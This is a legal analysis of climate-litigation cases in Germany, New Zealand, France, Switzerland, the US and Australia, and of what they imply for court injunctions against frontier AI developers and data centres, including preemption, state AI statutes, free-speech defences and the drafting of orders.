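Lliuya relied on a section of the German Civil Code that lets property owners demand an end to an "imminent interference" with their property. The law firm CMS explains in *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* that whoever is responsible must pay to remove the threat, even if they were not at fault.

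A court in Essen dismissed the case in 2016 because so many emitters had contributed to the danger, according to the law firm Noerr. The higher court in Hamm disagreed, allowed the case to continue and sent judges to Peru to inspect the site. It also rejected RWE's objection that the dispute was merely about the future. According to Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025), the court reasoned that RWE's past emissions had already created a legal relationship between the company and Lliuya.

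In its final judgment on 28 May 2025, the Hamm court accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for its share of such costs, but Lliuya lost because he had not proved that a flood threatened his own house. The court's expert estimated about a 1% chance that water from the lake would reach the house within 30 years, or roughly one in 3,000 each year. Any water that reached it would be only a few centimetres deep and would move too slowly to damage the building's structure. Lliuya's side wanted to use general statistics and add a "climate factor" to reflect future warming, but the judges preferred the expert's study of local conditions, according to EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025).

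The ruling does not show that a 1% risk is always too small. If a shallow flood would do €10,000 of damage, a 1% chance of it has an expected cost of €100, far less than the €17,000 Lliuya wanted from RWE alone. The judges did not have to consider a 1% chance that the whole town would drown. Lliuya may also have weakened his case by bringing a property claim, which focused it on one house when the flood defences would have protected many people.

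The court's view of liability did not affect the result, so it is less secure than it may appear. In May 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on climate cases brought against the carmakers BMW and Mercedes-Benz. Chambers reports that the Federal Court did not accept that civil courts have a role in deciding companies' duties to cut emissions. The two German rulings do not necessarily conflict, because a claim for a share of the cost of flood defences is different from a demand for lower emissions.

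### A New Zealand case that Parliament ended

Mike Smith, a Māori climate leader, sued seven companies that together accounted for about a third of New Zealand's greenhouse gas emissions. They included the dairy company Fonterra, a steelmaker and several energy companies. Smith later dropped his claim against one of the seven. He asked for declarations and injunctions rather than money. The injunctions would require each company's emissions to peak by 2025, fall in stages and reach net zero by 2050. Alternatively, he asked the court to order the companies to stop their net emissions immediately, with the option of suspending that order.

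He relied on public nuisance, negligence and a new legal wrong of damaging the climate system. In 2021 the Court of Appeal rejected all three claims without a trial. It thought that deciding how fast companies should cut emissions would affect too many people who could not take part in the case.

The New Zealand Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024, holding that the claims were arguable, which was the only question it had to decide. Columbia Law School reports that the judges drew on old cases about sewage and polluted rivers, in which someone who contributed to a shared nuisance could be liable for it. In their view, the global scale of the problem did not necessarily excuse individual contributors, and the difficulties of causation did not justify ending the case before hearing the evidence.

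A 15-week trial due to begin in April 2027 would have tested whether an order against six companies could make enough difference to the climate to be justified. But on 18 August 2026 Parliament voted 67 to 53 to pass a law barring tort claims, including nuisance and negligence, over the climate effects of greenhouse gases. The New Zealand Government's *Climate Change Response (Tort Liability) Amendment Bill* applied the bar to Smith's case by name. The bar covered declarations and temporary injunctions as well as final orders, but people could still sue over a factory's ash or smell.

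The government's stated reason was that Smith's case could create a "parallel and contradictory regime" alongside its own climate policy. Columbia Law School points out that the companies had lobbied for a change in the law and given ministers a draft in 2024, and that the government's climate laws offer no compensation to people harmed by climate change. The point about compensation is fair, but it does not apply directly to Smith, who wanted lower emissions. The government can say that its emissions trading scheme serves that aim, even if he thinks the scheme is too weak.

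### TotalEnergies and the duty to plan

French claimants could rely on a statute. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than a thousand people, many of whom made clothes for international brands. France responded in 2017 with a law that requires its largest companies to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan". The plan must identify serious risks that the company's activities pose to people and the environment, and set out reasonable measures to prevent them.

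Four associations and the City of Paris argued that the oil company TotalEnergies had left most of its climate risk out of its plan. The plan covered the 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that the company's own operations emitted in 2024, but not its scope 3 emissions, which the company estimated at 342 million tonnes.

TotalEnergies replied that no single company could stop global warming, that it did not control its customers, and that counting their emissions would do nothing to reduce them. The Paris Court of Justice (2026) rejected this defence on 25 June. It held that the law required a company to act on the serious risks to which it contributed, but did not make it answer for all the warming since the Industrial Revolution. The company had to make a reasonable effort, not achieve a particular result.

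The judges also held that scope 3 emissions came from the company's own activities, because a barrel of oil is inevitably burned once someone extracts and sells it. The UK Supreme Court had used similar reasoning in a 2024 case about an oil project in Surrey. In November 2026 Norway's Supreme Court ruled that the government had unlawfully approved three North Sea oil and gas fields without considering the emissions from burning their output abroad, according to *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields* (Drugmand, 2026).

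This reasoning does not answer the substitution argument. It shows that customers will burn whatever TotalEnergies sells them, but they might burn just as much if they bought from a rival instead. The Paris judges did not have to decide that question, because they ordered the company only to assess its emissions and plan for them.

The claimants had asked for much more, mainly that TotalEnergies cut its oil output by 37% and its gas output by 25% by 2030, compared with 2010, or make equivalent cuts in emissions. They also wanted it to abandon new fields in which it had not yet decided to invest. The judges held that the law left the choice of measures to the company. They gave TotalEnergies six months from formal notice of the judgment to add scope 3 emissions, and measures to deal with them, to its plan, and imposed no daily fine for delay. TotalEnergies has appealed, as the law firm Debevoise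 reports in *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026), but the order applies in the meantime unless a court suspends it.

TotalEnergies expects its scope 3 emissions to rise to about 400 million tonnes by 2030, so it could produce a complete and accurate plan while its contribution to global warming grows. A hearing on 21 January 2027 will address the claims the judges left undecided. Columbia Law School's *Recognizing Scope 3, Reserving the Remedy* considers two possibilities. The court might ask only whether the new measures satisfy the statute, or it might find that it must compare them with scientific pathways for limiting warming. For the second approach, the judges would need to know how much one company should cut, which is the problem that led to Milieudefensie's defeat.

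### The islanders' case against Holcim

A Swiss case could test whether a court will, without a special statute, order one company to cut its emissions. Four residents of Pari, a low-lying Indonesian island that has flooded repeatedly, sued the cement producer Holcim in January 2023 in Zug, where the company has its headquarters. They argue that Holcim's emissions are excessive and violate their personality rights, which in Swiss law protect interests such as life and health. They want Holcim to reduce its emissions and compensate them for present and future harm.

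On 17 December 2025 the Cantonal Court of Zug agreed to hear the case. The court ruled only on whether the claim was admissible, as the law firm Bär & Karrer stresses in *When Global Emissions Reach the Court Room* (2026). Holcim said it would appeal, and the court will decide whether Holcim has done anything wrong only if the ruling on admissibility stands, according to the law firm Schellenberg Wittmer (2025).

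### Five producers instead of thousands

The substitution argument is unusually strong in climate cases because there are so many emitters. It is weaker when only a few companies can carry out the dangerous activity, as with building the most capable AI models.

Suppose only five companies in the world can make a toxic chemical. Each makes a fifth of the supply, their factories are running at full capacity, and a new factory takes four years to build. If a court closes one of the five, the others cannot replace its output straight away, so total production falls by 20%. They might replace four fifths of the lost output after four years, but by then the court could have heard the whole case.

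The claimant might also sue all five. If one court had power over them all, only new companies could take over their customers. Smith's case came close to this within New Zealand, where his defendants produced a third of the country's emissions, but not globally, because they produced only a tiny part of the world's. If two of the five chemical companies were abroad and beyond the court's reach, the substitution argument would apply to them.

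The number of producers also affects a company's duty. The factors in the Shell ruling included a company's contribution to the danger and its power to reduce it, and one of five producers has more of both than one of thousands. The other producers' reaction is harder to predict. They might follow a court-ordered safety measure because they expected to be sued next. If the court closed the company, they might instead hire its engineers and expand faster, which could move the danger somewhere with weaker safeguards.

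### When one producer could cause the catastrophe

The causation problem changes again if a single company could cause the whole disaster. Suppose five laboratories each keep an engineered virus, and each has an independent 2% chance a year of letting it escape and start a pandemic. The chance of at least one escape is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If a court closes one laboratory and the others carry on, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. The order removes nearly all of the risk that the closed laboratory added. The case also meets the ordinary causation test, because a pandemic that began with an escape from one laboratory would not have happened then but for that laboratory. Its owner cannot argue, as an oil company can, that its contribution was too small to notice.

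But the owner can still use the substitution argument. If the other four laboratories take over four fifths of the closed laboratory's work, and the risk moves with the work, each has a 2.4% chance of an escape. The chance of at least one escape is then 1 − 0.976⁴, or about 9.3%, so the order reduces the danger by only about a third of a percentage point. If the pandemic would kill a million people, the order would still prevent about 3,500 expected deaths each year. A judge could reasonably find that worthwhile, although the claimant would need good evidence about the other laboratories to prove the reduction.

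The hardest case is one in which a rival is certain to do the same dangerous thing a little later. If one company is about to release the virus and another will release it next year, an order against the first would delay the pandemic by only a year, but that might be long enough to develop a vaccine or take the second company to court. The second company's plans are also a poor excuse for the first, just as someone about to poison a reservoir could not defeat an injunction by proving that someone else would poison it later.

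## When judges leave a risk to legislators

New Zealand's Parliament passed a law to end Mike Smith's case. Judges in other countries have ended such cases themselves because they thought elected politicians should decide how to deal with a danger to the whole of society. Their argument relies on the separation of powers, the division of government between legislature, executive and courts. An American judge who accepts it may dismiss the dispute as a political question, and an Australian judge may hold that the government owes no duty of care over matters of "core policy". Judges may also conclude that a statute already prevents them from deciding the matter.

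### The argument and the replies to it

The best-known account of judges' lack of expertise comes from the US Supreme Court's *American Elec. Power Co., Inc. v. Connecticut* (2011), a case about carbon dioxide from power stations. Justice Ginsburg wrote that federal judges "lack the scientific, economic, and technological resources" of an expert agency. They can't commission studies or invite public comment on a draft rule, and must rely on the evidence the parties present. A trial judge's ruling also doesn't bind other judges, so two identical power stations could face different emissions limits.

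Ginsburg somewhat overstated this, because American federal judges can appoint their own experts. The trial judge in *Reserve Mining* appointed a pathologist from the Mayo Clinic to advise on the fibres in Lake Superior. The comparison with an agency also assumes that an agency has the power to act. If none does, a judge who declines to decide leaves the decision to the company that creates the danger.

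Courts also hear mainly from the two sides in a case. An order to close a power station affects its workers and customers, who may have no say in the lawsuit. In *American Electric Power* the claimants sued five companies, but their lawyers estimated that "thousands or hundreds or tens" of other large emitters might face similar lawsuits. A legislature can hold hearings for everyone and write one rule for the whole industry. Courts can partly make up for this by accepting written arguments, called briefs, from outsiders. In *Suncor v. Boulder County*, a pending climate case, more than 60 groups filed such briefs with the Supreme Court, among them ranchers, Native American tribes, economists and retired military commanders, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*. But few trials attract that much attention, and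 nobody cross-examines the people who write the briefs.

Another argument for leaving a risk to legislators is that they have a mandate to weigh the costs. Deciding how much carbon dioxide is too much means deciding how much more people should pay for electricity now to reduce flooding later. Voters can remove a legislator who gets this wrong, but not a federal judge. But judges already weigh costs and dangers in ordinary negligence and nuisance cases. When a claimant relies on a constitution, a statute or a human rights treaty, the court is applying a right that politicians have already enacted. Unlike a catastrophe that a court declined to prevent, an ordinary nuisance ruling is also reversible, because politicians can pass a statute to override it, as New Zealand's did.

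Elected bodies may also fail to act, sometimes for bad reasons. People who will suffer in 2080 may have no vote today, and a company with billions at stake will lobby harder than millions of people who each bear a small risk. But a legislature's inaction is hard to interpret. It may have considered a ban and rejected it, been deadlocked, or never looked at the question. Courts have a much better reason for restraint when a legislature has considered and rejected a ban than when it was deadlocked or ignored the question.

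Lastly, a judge may have to spend years supervising an order to transform an industry, which was one of the Ninth Circuit's objections in *Juliana*. Such supervision is difficult but possible. American judges have supervised school desegregation and prison conditions for decades, with mixed results.

These arguments make a good case against asking a judge to invent emissions limits for a whole industry. They are much weaker when the claimant only wants the court to enforce a limit that a legislature has already set, or to stop one company from doing one dangerous thing, which courts are ordinarily asked to do in nuisance cases.

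### American Electric Power v. Connecticut

Eight states, New York City and three land trusts had sued five power companies that ran fossil-fuel plants in 20 states. They called the companies' contribution to global warming a public nuisance and asked the court to cap each company's emissions and lower the cap every year. They relied mainly on federal common law, a small body of judge-made rules for national matters such as pollution that crosses state borders. Under similar rules, the Supreme Court had ordered New York City in 1931 to stop dumping garbage off the New Jersey coast.

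The trial judge dismissed the claims as political questions, but an appeal court revived them. The Supreme Court split four to four on whether the claimants could sue at all, which left in place the appeal court's ruling that they could. All eight justices then agreed that the federal claim failed because a statute had displaced, or replaced, the judge-made federal law behind it. A statute displaces such law if it directly addresses the question at issue. The Clean Air Act does so because it authorises the EPA to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. It also lets people petition the agency for a limit and challenge its answer in court. The claimants could therefore seek the same remedy through the statute, and the justices saw "no room for a parallel track".

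The EPA had not yet set any limits for these plants, but the Court held that this made no difference because Congress had given the agency the decision whether to regulate. Even if the EPA decided against any limits, judges could not use federal nuisance law to impose them. They could only review whether the agency's decision was lawful. This part of the ruling is the harshest for people who fear a distant danger, because a statute can end their claim before anyone has done anything about it.

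The Court did not hold that the Constitution stops judges from hearing such claims, and it left open whether the claimants could sue under state nuisance law. State law is harder for Congress to override than federal common law, because preemption (overriding state law) often requires evidence that this was Congress's "clear and manifest" purpose, while displacement (overriding federal common law) does not.

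### Suncor v. Boulder County

Many climate claimants have since turned to state law. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 for nuisance, trespass and other wrongs under state law, seeking damages and other relief. In May 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court let the case continue, without saying whether the claims would succeed. Two justices dissented. According to the Climate Litigation Database, they thought the federal government's control of foreign affairs ruled out the international part of Boulder's claims.

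The US Supreme Court agreed on 23 February 2026 to review that decision. The companies had asked it to decide whether federal law bars state-law claims over the effects of interstate and international emissions on the global climate. *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026), the Court's official statement of the questions, also asks whether the Court has jurisdiction. Federal rules generally let the Court review a state case only after the state courts have finished with it, and Boulder's claims have not reached trial.

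The justices heard the case on 5 October. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that the companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, argued that the Constitution's structure leaves greenhouse gases to federal law, because a state may not regulate conduct beyond its borders. Justice Elena Kagan asked what text and precedent supported this. Chief Justice John Roberts, who had dissented in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, pointed out that people often sue in their own state over harm that began in another.

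The companies' other argument, that the Clean Air Act preempts Boulder's claims, may be the greater threat to its case. Boulder's lawyer said the case was about deception rather than emissions, but in much of the questioning the justices treated it as a dispute over interstate pollution, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested that Boulder faced a "wall of precedents". The companies' position is awkward because they say the statute leaves the problem to the EPA, which has recently disavowed its authority over greenhouse gases. Drugmand reports that the justices spent little time on this conflict.

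They seemed more interested in jurisdiction. Shanmugam conceded that the companies' only injury so far was the cost of defending themselves. Justice Samuel Alito, who owns oil company shares, withdrew a week before the hearing, so eight justices will decide the case. If they split evenly, the Colorado ruling will stand but set no national precedent. The Court has not ruled yet but usually decides the cases it has heard by early July.

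Boulder seeks damages, but the companies it is suing argue that the lawsuit is really an attempt to regulate emissions. If that argument defeats a claim for damages, it would almost certainly defeat a claim for an injunction, which regulates conduct directly.

### Two Australian cases

Eight teenagers asked the Federal Court of Australia to stop the environment minister from approving the expansion of a coal mine. In *Sharma and Others v Minister for the Environment* (2021), Justice Mordecai Bromberg held that the minister owed Australian children a duty to take reasonable care not to cause them personal injury when she made her decision. But he refused a *quia timet* injunction because the teenagers had not shown that she would breach the duty. The minister later approved the expansion.

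All three appeal judges reversed the finding of a duty in March 2022, but for different reasons. Chief Justice James Allsop thought the minister's duty was political rather than legal, according to the law firm Maddocks' *The Federal Court Appeal in Sharma*. AUSPUBLAW's *Is Climate Change Justiciable?* (2022) explains that both he and Justice Michael Wheelahan considered courts unsuited to resolving the many kinds of question behind climate policy. Justice Jonathan Beach disagreed that policy considerations ruled out a duty and decided against the teenagers on other grounds, according to the law firm Mallesons' *the federal court beats back landmark tortious duty of care*. *Sharma* therefore supports the separation of powers argument less strongly than the unanimous result suggests.

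The argument did decide *Pabai v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2025) in the Federal Court of Australia. Pabai Pabai and Guy Paul Kabai, from the low-lying Torres Strait islands of Boigu and Saibai, sued the Australian government for negligence over the emissions targets it set in 2015, 2020, 2021 and 2022, and over delays in paying for sea walls.

Justice Michael Wigney accepted much of the islanders' evidence. He found that climate change had ravaged the islands, and that the government had paid "scant if any regard" to the best available science when it set the first three targets. But he ruled against the islanders, holding that the targets were core government policy. Earlier decisions had placed such policy outside the law of negligence because courts had "no proper criterion" for judging whether it was reasonable. He applied the same rule to the funding of the sea walls. He also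 found that any extra warming from the weak targets was too small to have contributed materially to the islanders' harm, and that negligence law did not recognise the loss of their traditional culture as damage. He refused to grant an injunction or a declaration. Unless the law changed, he wrote, the only real options for people in the islanders' position were advocacy, protest and "recourse via the ballot box".

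Wigney could find the targets inconsistent with the science and still say he had no criterion for judging them, because the science shows only what Australia would have to do to play its part in limiting warming to 1.5°C, not how much economic cost a reasonable government should accept for that purpose. He held that a government could take such costs into account. The Dutch courts in *Urgenda* found a criterion in treaty rights, international consensus and the government's abandoned target, but Wigney was a single judge applying negligence law and was bound by appeal court decisions. His advice about voting is also little help to the residents of a few small islands, who can't outvote the rest of the country.

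The core policy rule protects governments. It would be a serious obstacle to an Australian who sued the government for failing to regulate AI. A company that trains a model could not easily rely on the rule, because it is not making government policy.

### Does federal law override state claims about AI?

Congress does not appear to have passed any statute that regulates advanced AI as the Clean Air Act regulates power stations. No federal agency has a general power to license the training of AI models or to limit how dangerous they may be. A federal nuisance claim against a frontier developer is therefore unlikely to be displaced, though judges might well refuse to recognize it, since the older cases were about air and water. If Congress did give an agency that power, *American Electric Power* suggests that any such claim would end immediately, whether or not the agency used the power.

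State-law claims are more promising, but federal politicians have tried to limit what states can do about AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a provision meant to discourage states from regulating AI for up to ten years. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order in which he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also called for a proposed federal statute that would override many of those laws.

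An executive order does not normally override state law unless a statute or the Constitution gives it that effect. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president could not force Texas to follow a ruling of the International Court of Justice by issuing a memorandum. The task force also has little obvious connection with a nuisance claim, which rests on general law, not a law about AI. Foreign policy is a partial exception. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California insurance law because it conflicted with a president's agreements with European governments. An AI developer could argue that an injunction would interfere with national policy on competition with China, much as the Colorado dissenters argued about emissions abroad. The developer would need to identify an agreement or settled policy that the injunction contradicted,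 since a general wish to stay ahead of China is probably too vague.

*Suncor* could change this, depending on the reason the Court gives:

| Possible ruling | Boulder's case | A state-law claim against an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| No jurisdiction yet, or a 4–4 split | Continues in Colorado | Little change |
| The Clean Air Act preempts the claims | Mostly or entirely ends | Little change, because AI has no similar statute |
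| The Constitution bars a state from applying its law to harm caused largely elsewhere | Mostly or entirely ends | Much harder outside the state where the developer works |
| Federal law does not bar the claims | Continues in Colorado | Somewhat easier |

Even the third ruling might let a claimant sue where the dangerous work happens. In *International Paper Co. v. Ouellette* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act did not prevent people from suing a polluter under the law of the state where the pollution began. Several leading AI developers are headquartered in California, so a court there could apply California law to work done in the state.

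### Did the states choose disclosure instead?

Three states have passed laws specifically about the dangers of frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

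None of the three requires a developer to get permission before it trains a model. A developer could therefore argue that politicians considered catastrophic risk and chose disclosure and audits over bans. The history of the bills supports this argument. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have let the state's attorney general seek injunctions against unsafe developers, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 relies on fines of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. New York's original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version the governor accepted dropped that ban.

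But declining to create a new remedy is different from abolishing the old ones. Judges usually presume that a legislature leaves existing claims such as nuisance in place unless it clearly removes them, and SB 53 expressly preserves rights and remedies under other laws. *American Electric Power* is also a poor comparison, because the Clean Air Act offered the claimants another way to get emissions limits, while no official can use SB 53 to limit a model's dangerous capabilities or stop its training. California's Civil Code says that nothing done under the "express authority" of a statute can be a nuisance, but SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how it manages risks and does not expressly authorise it to create them.

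SB 53 might even help a claimant. It requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, so breaking a promise in that framework is unlawful. Someone with standing under California's Unfair Competition Law could ask a court to order compliance. The developer would reply that only the attorney general may enforce SB 53, but that restriction is about fines and does not mention injunctions. The claimant's reading seems better, though it would not help much if the framework contained only vague promises.

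The California statute therefore leaves room for an injunction, and judges in New York and Illinois would have to check their own statutes for any sign that legislators intended otherwise. But the history may influence how judges use their discretion. A judge who knows that the governor vetoed a stronger law may hesitate to halt a company's training, and be more willing to order a safety test the company has already promised.

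### Is training a model a form of speech?

A developer could also invoke the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. An injunction against publication is a prior restraint, an order forbidding speech before it happens, and American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of penalties imposed afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A research paper about how to train a model is clearly speech. Computer code can be speech too, as the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a professor wanted to post encryption programs online.

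Fear of a catastrophe has overcome this objection at least once. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, because mistakenly ruling for the magazine might lead to nuclear war. The government could rely on a statute on atomic secrets, which a private claimant worried about AI could not. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. An injunction against publishing research can quickly become useless if others publish similar work.

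The claimant has a better answer when the dispute is about training or operating a model, because both are conduct. A company trains a model by running thousands of chips for weeks or months, and may then let the model control other computers. The people who design a nuclear reactor also write equations and exchange ideas, but a court can stop them from switching it on. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop under a nuisance law because prostitution was taking place there. The closure also stopped the sale of books, but the state was not punishing anyone for selling them.

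A developer might reply that its model's answers are speech and that training is a necessary step in producing them, as printing is for a newspaper. Courts have not settled this. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

If the claimant fears that thieves will steal the model or that it will break into other computers, an order to secure or shut it down has nothing to do with the ideas it expresses. If the claimant instead fears that the model will explain how to make a virus, the order partly targets what the model tells people, and a judge would probably examine it more strictly.

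Publishing a model's weights falls between publishing a research paper and training a model. People use weights mainly to make a computer do something, and almost nobody reads them to learn what someone thinks. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeal court upheld an injunction against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but held that the order targeted what the program did when run. That reasoning would help someone trying to stop the release of dangerous weights, but the injunction in *Corley* enforced a specific copyright statute, and no comparable federal statute forbids publishing a dangerous model.

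## What a forward-looking order can require

A judge who decides to restrain a dangerous activity still has to choose the terms of the order. The mildest states what the law is and carries no penalty, and the strongest is a permanent ban. The dispute between the Doyles and Norfield, the company that wants to store solvent uphill from their well, could end in any of these:

| Order | What the claimant must show | How the court would check compliance |
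|---|---|---|
| Declaration: the store would be a nuisance | A live dispute, and that the plan is unlawful | It usually doesn't, unless the claimant comes back for an injunction |
| Disclosure: publish what is in the drums | A legal duty to reveal the information | It compares what Norfield published with the list in the order |
| Assessment first: study the groundwater before storing anything | A law that requires the study, and that the study is missing or inadequate | It reads the study for serious gaps but does not redo the science |
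| Target: keep solvent in the groundwater below a set level, by any means | A duty to limit the harm, and evidence for the figure | It looks at measurements on the dates the order sets |
| Conditions: line the floor and pay for outside inspections | That the store is unlawfully dangerous without them, and that they would help | It relies on the inspectors' reports |
| Suspension: no drums until an engineer certifies the lining | That going ahead now risks irreparable harm | It checks that the field is empty, then reads the certificate |
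| Permanent ban: no solvent on this land | That no lesser safeguard would be enough | It checks that the field stays empty |

The ranking is approximate, because a target that Norfield could not meet would amount to a ban, and a company might prefer a month's pause to publishing a trade secret. Milder orders usually require less proof of danger, but they also achieve less. For example, Norfield could obey a disclosure order by publishing an accurate list of drums that are about to leak, without fixing them.

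### Engineered bacteria on a potato field

In 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, approved what would have been the first release of genetically engineered organisms into the open environment under its rules. Two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to protect crops from frost by spreading altered bacteria on them. They hoped these would displace the natural bacteria that help frost form on leaves. NIH's advisory committee split 7 to 5 over a plan for six sites, then voted 19 to 0 for a one-site version.

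Environmental groups sued, and a judge halted the experiment a week before it was due to start. The appeal court upheld that part of his order in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). Judge J. Skelly Wright, who had also written the leaded petrol ruling in *Ethyl*, found that NIH had failed to consider what the bacteria might do if they spread beyond the field. NIH had addressed the question in one sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal, which said that few living cells would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival.

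The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study significant environmental effects before they act, and Wright held that going ahead without an adequate study would itself be an irreparable injury. So the claimants did not have to prove that the bacteria were dangerous. The experiment could resume once NIH had made a serious assessment, whatever the result.

The university argued that the statute binds only federal agencies. Wright replied that the university needed NIH's approval because it took federal research money, and that an approval given in breach of the statute was invalid. This reasoning does not apply to a company that needs no federal approval. The trial judge had refused to stop NIH from approving experiments that private companies submitted voluntarily.

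However, he had barred NIH from approving any other release by the institutions it funded. The appeal court struck out that ban as too broad, because NIH might assess each later experiment properly. Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but complained that the claimants had not objected while NIH was considering the experiment, and he warned that delays from lawsuits could cripple a promising science. According to *Deliberate Release* (1988), the first approved field test of altered bacteria began in 1987. By then a court had upheld a federal permit for such testing, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986).

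### A ban that went too far

The Supreme Court took a stricter view of such orders in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms*, the case about engineered alfalfa. The Agriculture Department had approved the crop without the full environmental study the law required, and about 3,000 farmers had planted it, according to Legal Planet's *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Decision in Monsanto case* (2010). The trial judge cancelled the approval. He also barred the department from allowing even limited planting before it finished the study, and banned almost all new planting nationwide.

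The Supreme Court struck down both prohibitions by seven votes to one. The department might have allowed planting only far from the claimants' fields, which might not have harmed them. According to ELR's *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the claimants conceded that cancelling the approval would be enough to protect them, so the judge had no reason to add an injunction. The law firm Dorsey (2010) stresses the justices' warning that judges in environmental cases should not put a "thumb on the scales" in favour of an injunction.

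Monsanto won less than it seemed to because, as Legal Planet points out, the approval remained cancelled and farmers still could not buy the seed. But the department finished its study in December 2010 and approved the crop without restrictions a month later. An order to assess a risk delays the decision and produces information, but the authority may then make the same decision again.

Such orders are now harder to get in federal court. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on how much to study. It added that a flawed study does not necessarily invalidate a project's approval.

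### How broad an order may be

In *eBay*, the Supreme Court held that a claimant who proves a legal wrong does not automatically get an injunction, and that a judge may not refuse one under a blanket rule. The trial judge had denied MercExchange an injunction largely because it was willing to license its patent and did not use it commercially. The Court held that some patent owners in that position, such as university researchers, might still qualify.

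Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, added that when a patent covers only a small part of a product, the patent owner can gain undue leverage from the threat of an injunction, and damages may be enough. Damages would not be enough against a lethal danger, but his concern still partly applies. If the company can remove a product's one dangerous feature, a judge has little reason to stop the whole product.

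In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to grant injunctions broader than necessary to give the claimants complete relief. The case concerned orders that had blocked a presidential policy nationwide. The majority accepted that an order protecting one person may unavoidably help others. In its example, one person sues a neighbour for playing loud music at night, and an order to turn the music down also helps everyone else on the street. Similarly, an order to prevent an engineered pandemic could not protect only the claimant.

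### The data centre at Pine Island

In 2026 a judge halted construction of a Google data centre in Pine Island, Minnesota, over a claim about an environmental study. Data centres house the computers that run AI. The developer, Ryan Companies, planned this one for a 482-acre site. Engineering News-Record's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota* puts the project's cost at $1 billion.

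The Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy sued the city and Ryan in October 2025, arguing that the city's review had not described the project clearly enough to assess its water use, noise and greenhouse gases. It first asked for a halt in December. Judge Patrick Biren refused on 29 December because construction was unlikely before July 2026, so no irreparable harm was imminent. He also declined to extend the city's deadlines for deciding on permits (Biren, 2025).

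By May the city had issued a permit and July was near. This time Biren granted a temporary restraining order, a short-term injunction. In his *Order and Memorandum Granting Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), he held that the group would lose its chance to challenge the review if building began. He also noted that the city had not handed over all the documents the group had requested. Those it did release suggested that the developer had a single large client in mind from the start, although the public review referred to tenants not yet identified. Minnesota's test was more lenient than the one in *Winter*, the naval sonar case, because the group had to show only that it might win.

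The lawsuit ended in a settlement, which the city council approved on 28 October 2026. According to MPR News' *Proposed Google data center in Pine Island to undergo new environmental review* (2026), Minnesota's pollution agency will supervise a new review covering water, energy, noise and light. Nobody may build until both the city and the agency approve a plan to limit the project's effects in those areas, but the city's earlier approvals remain in place.

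*Judge halts data center construction on public land* (Solis, 2026) reports that a federal administrative court also suspended the approval of a data centre in Nevada, because the government had probably not analysed its environmental effects properly. *New Mexico pressed pause on a massive data center* (Brown, 2026) reports that New Mexico's Supreme Court paused two permits for another. Most such lawsuits allege failures in environmental reviews or permits, as *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom* (Batt, 2026) explains.

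A claimant who fears AI itself could gain some time this way. But the Pine Island judge did not consider what anyone would do with the computers. A better study of the water supply would remove the objection without making any AI model safer, and Google could run the same models in another building.

### Terms that a defendant can follow

A company facing contempt has to know what the court has forbidden. In American federal courts, Rule 65 requires every injunction to state its terms specifically and to describe the required or forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring to another document (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026, *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies*). In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a judge should not find someone in contempt if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order prohibited what they did.

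An order not to train "dangerous" AI models would fail this test, because engineers and judges could disagree about which models it covered. A judge could instead forbid any training run that uses more than a stated amount of computing power until an outside laboratory has completed a list of named tests. That order would be clear, but more precise wording may stop covering the danger sooner as the technology changes. For example, a developer might later build an equally dangerous model with less computing power without violating the order.

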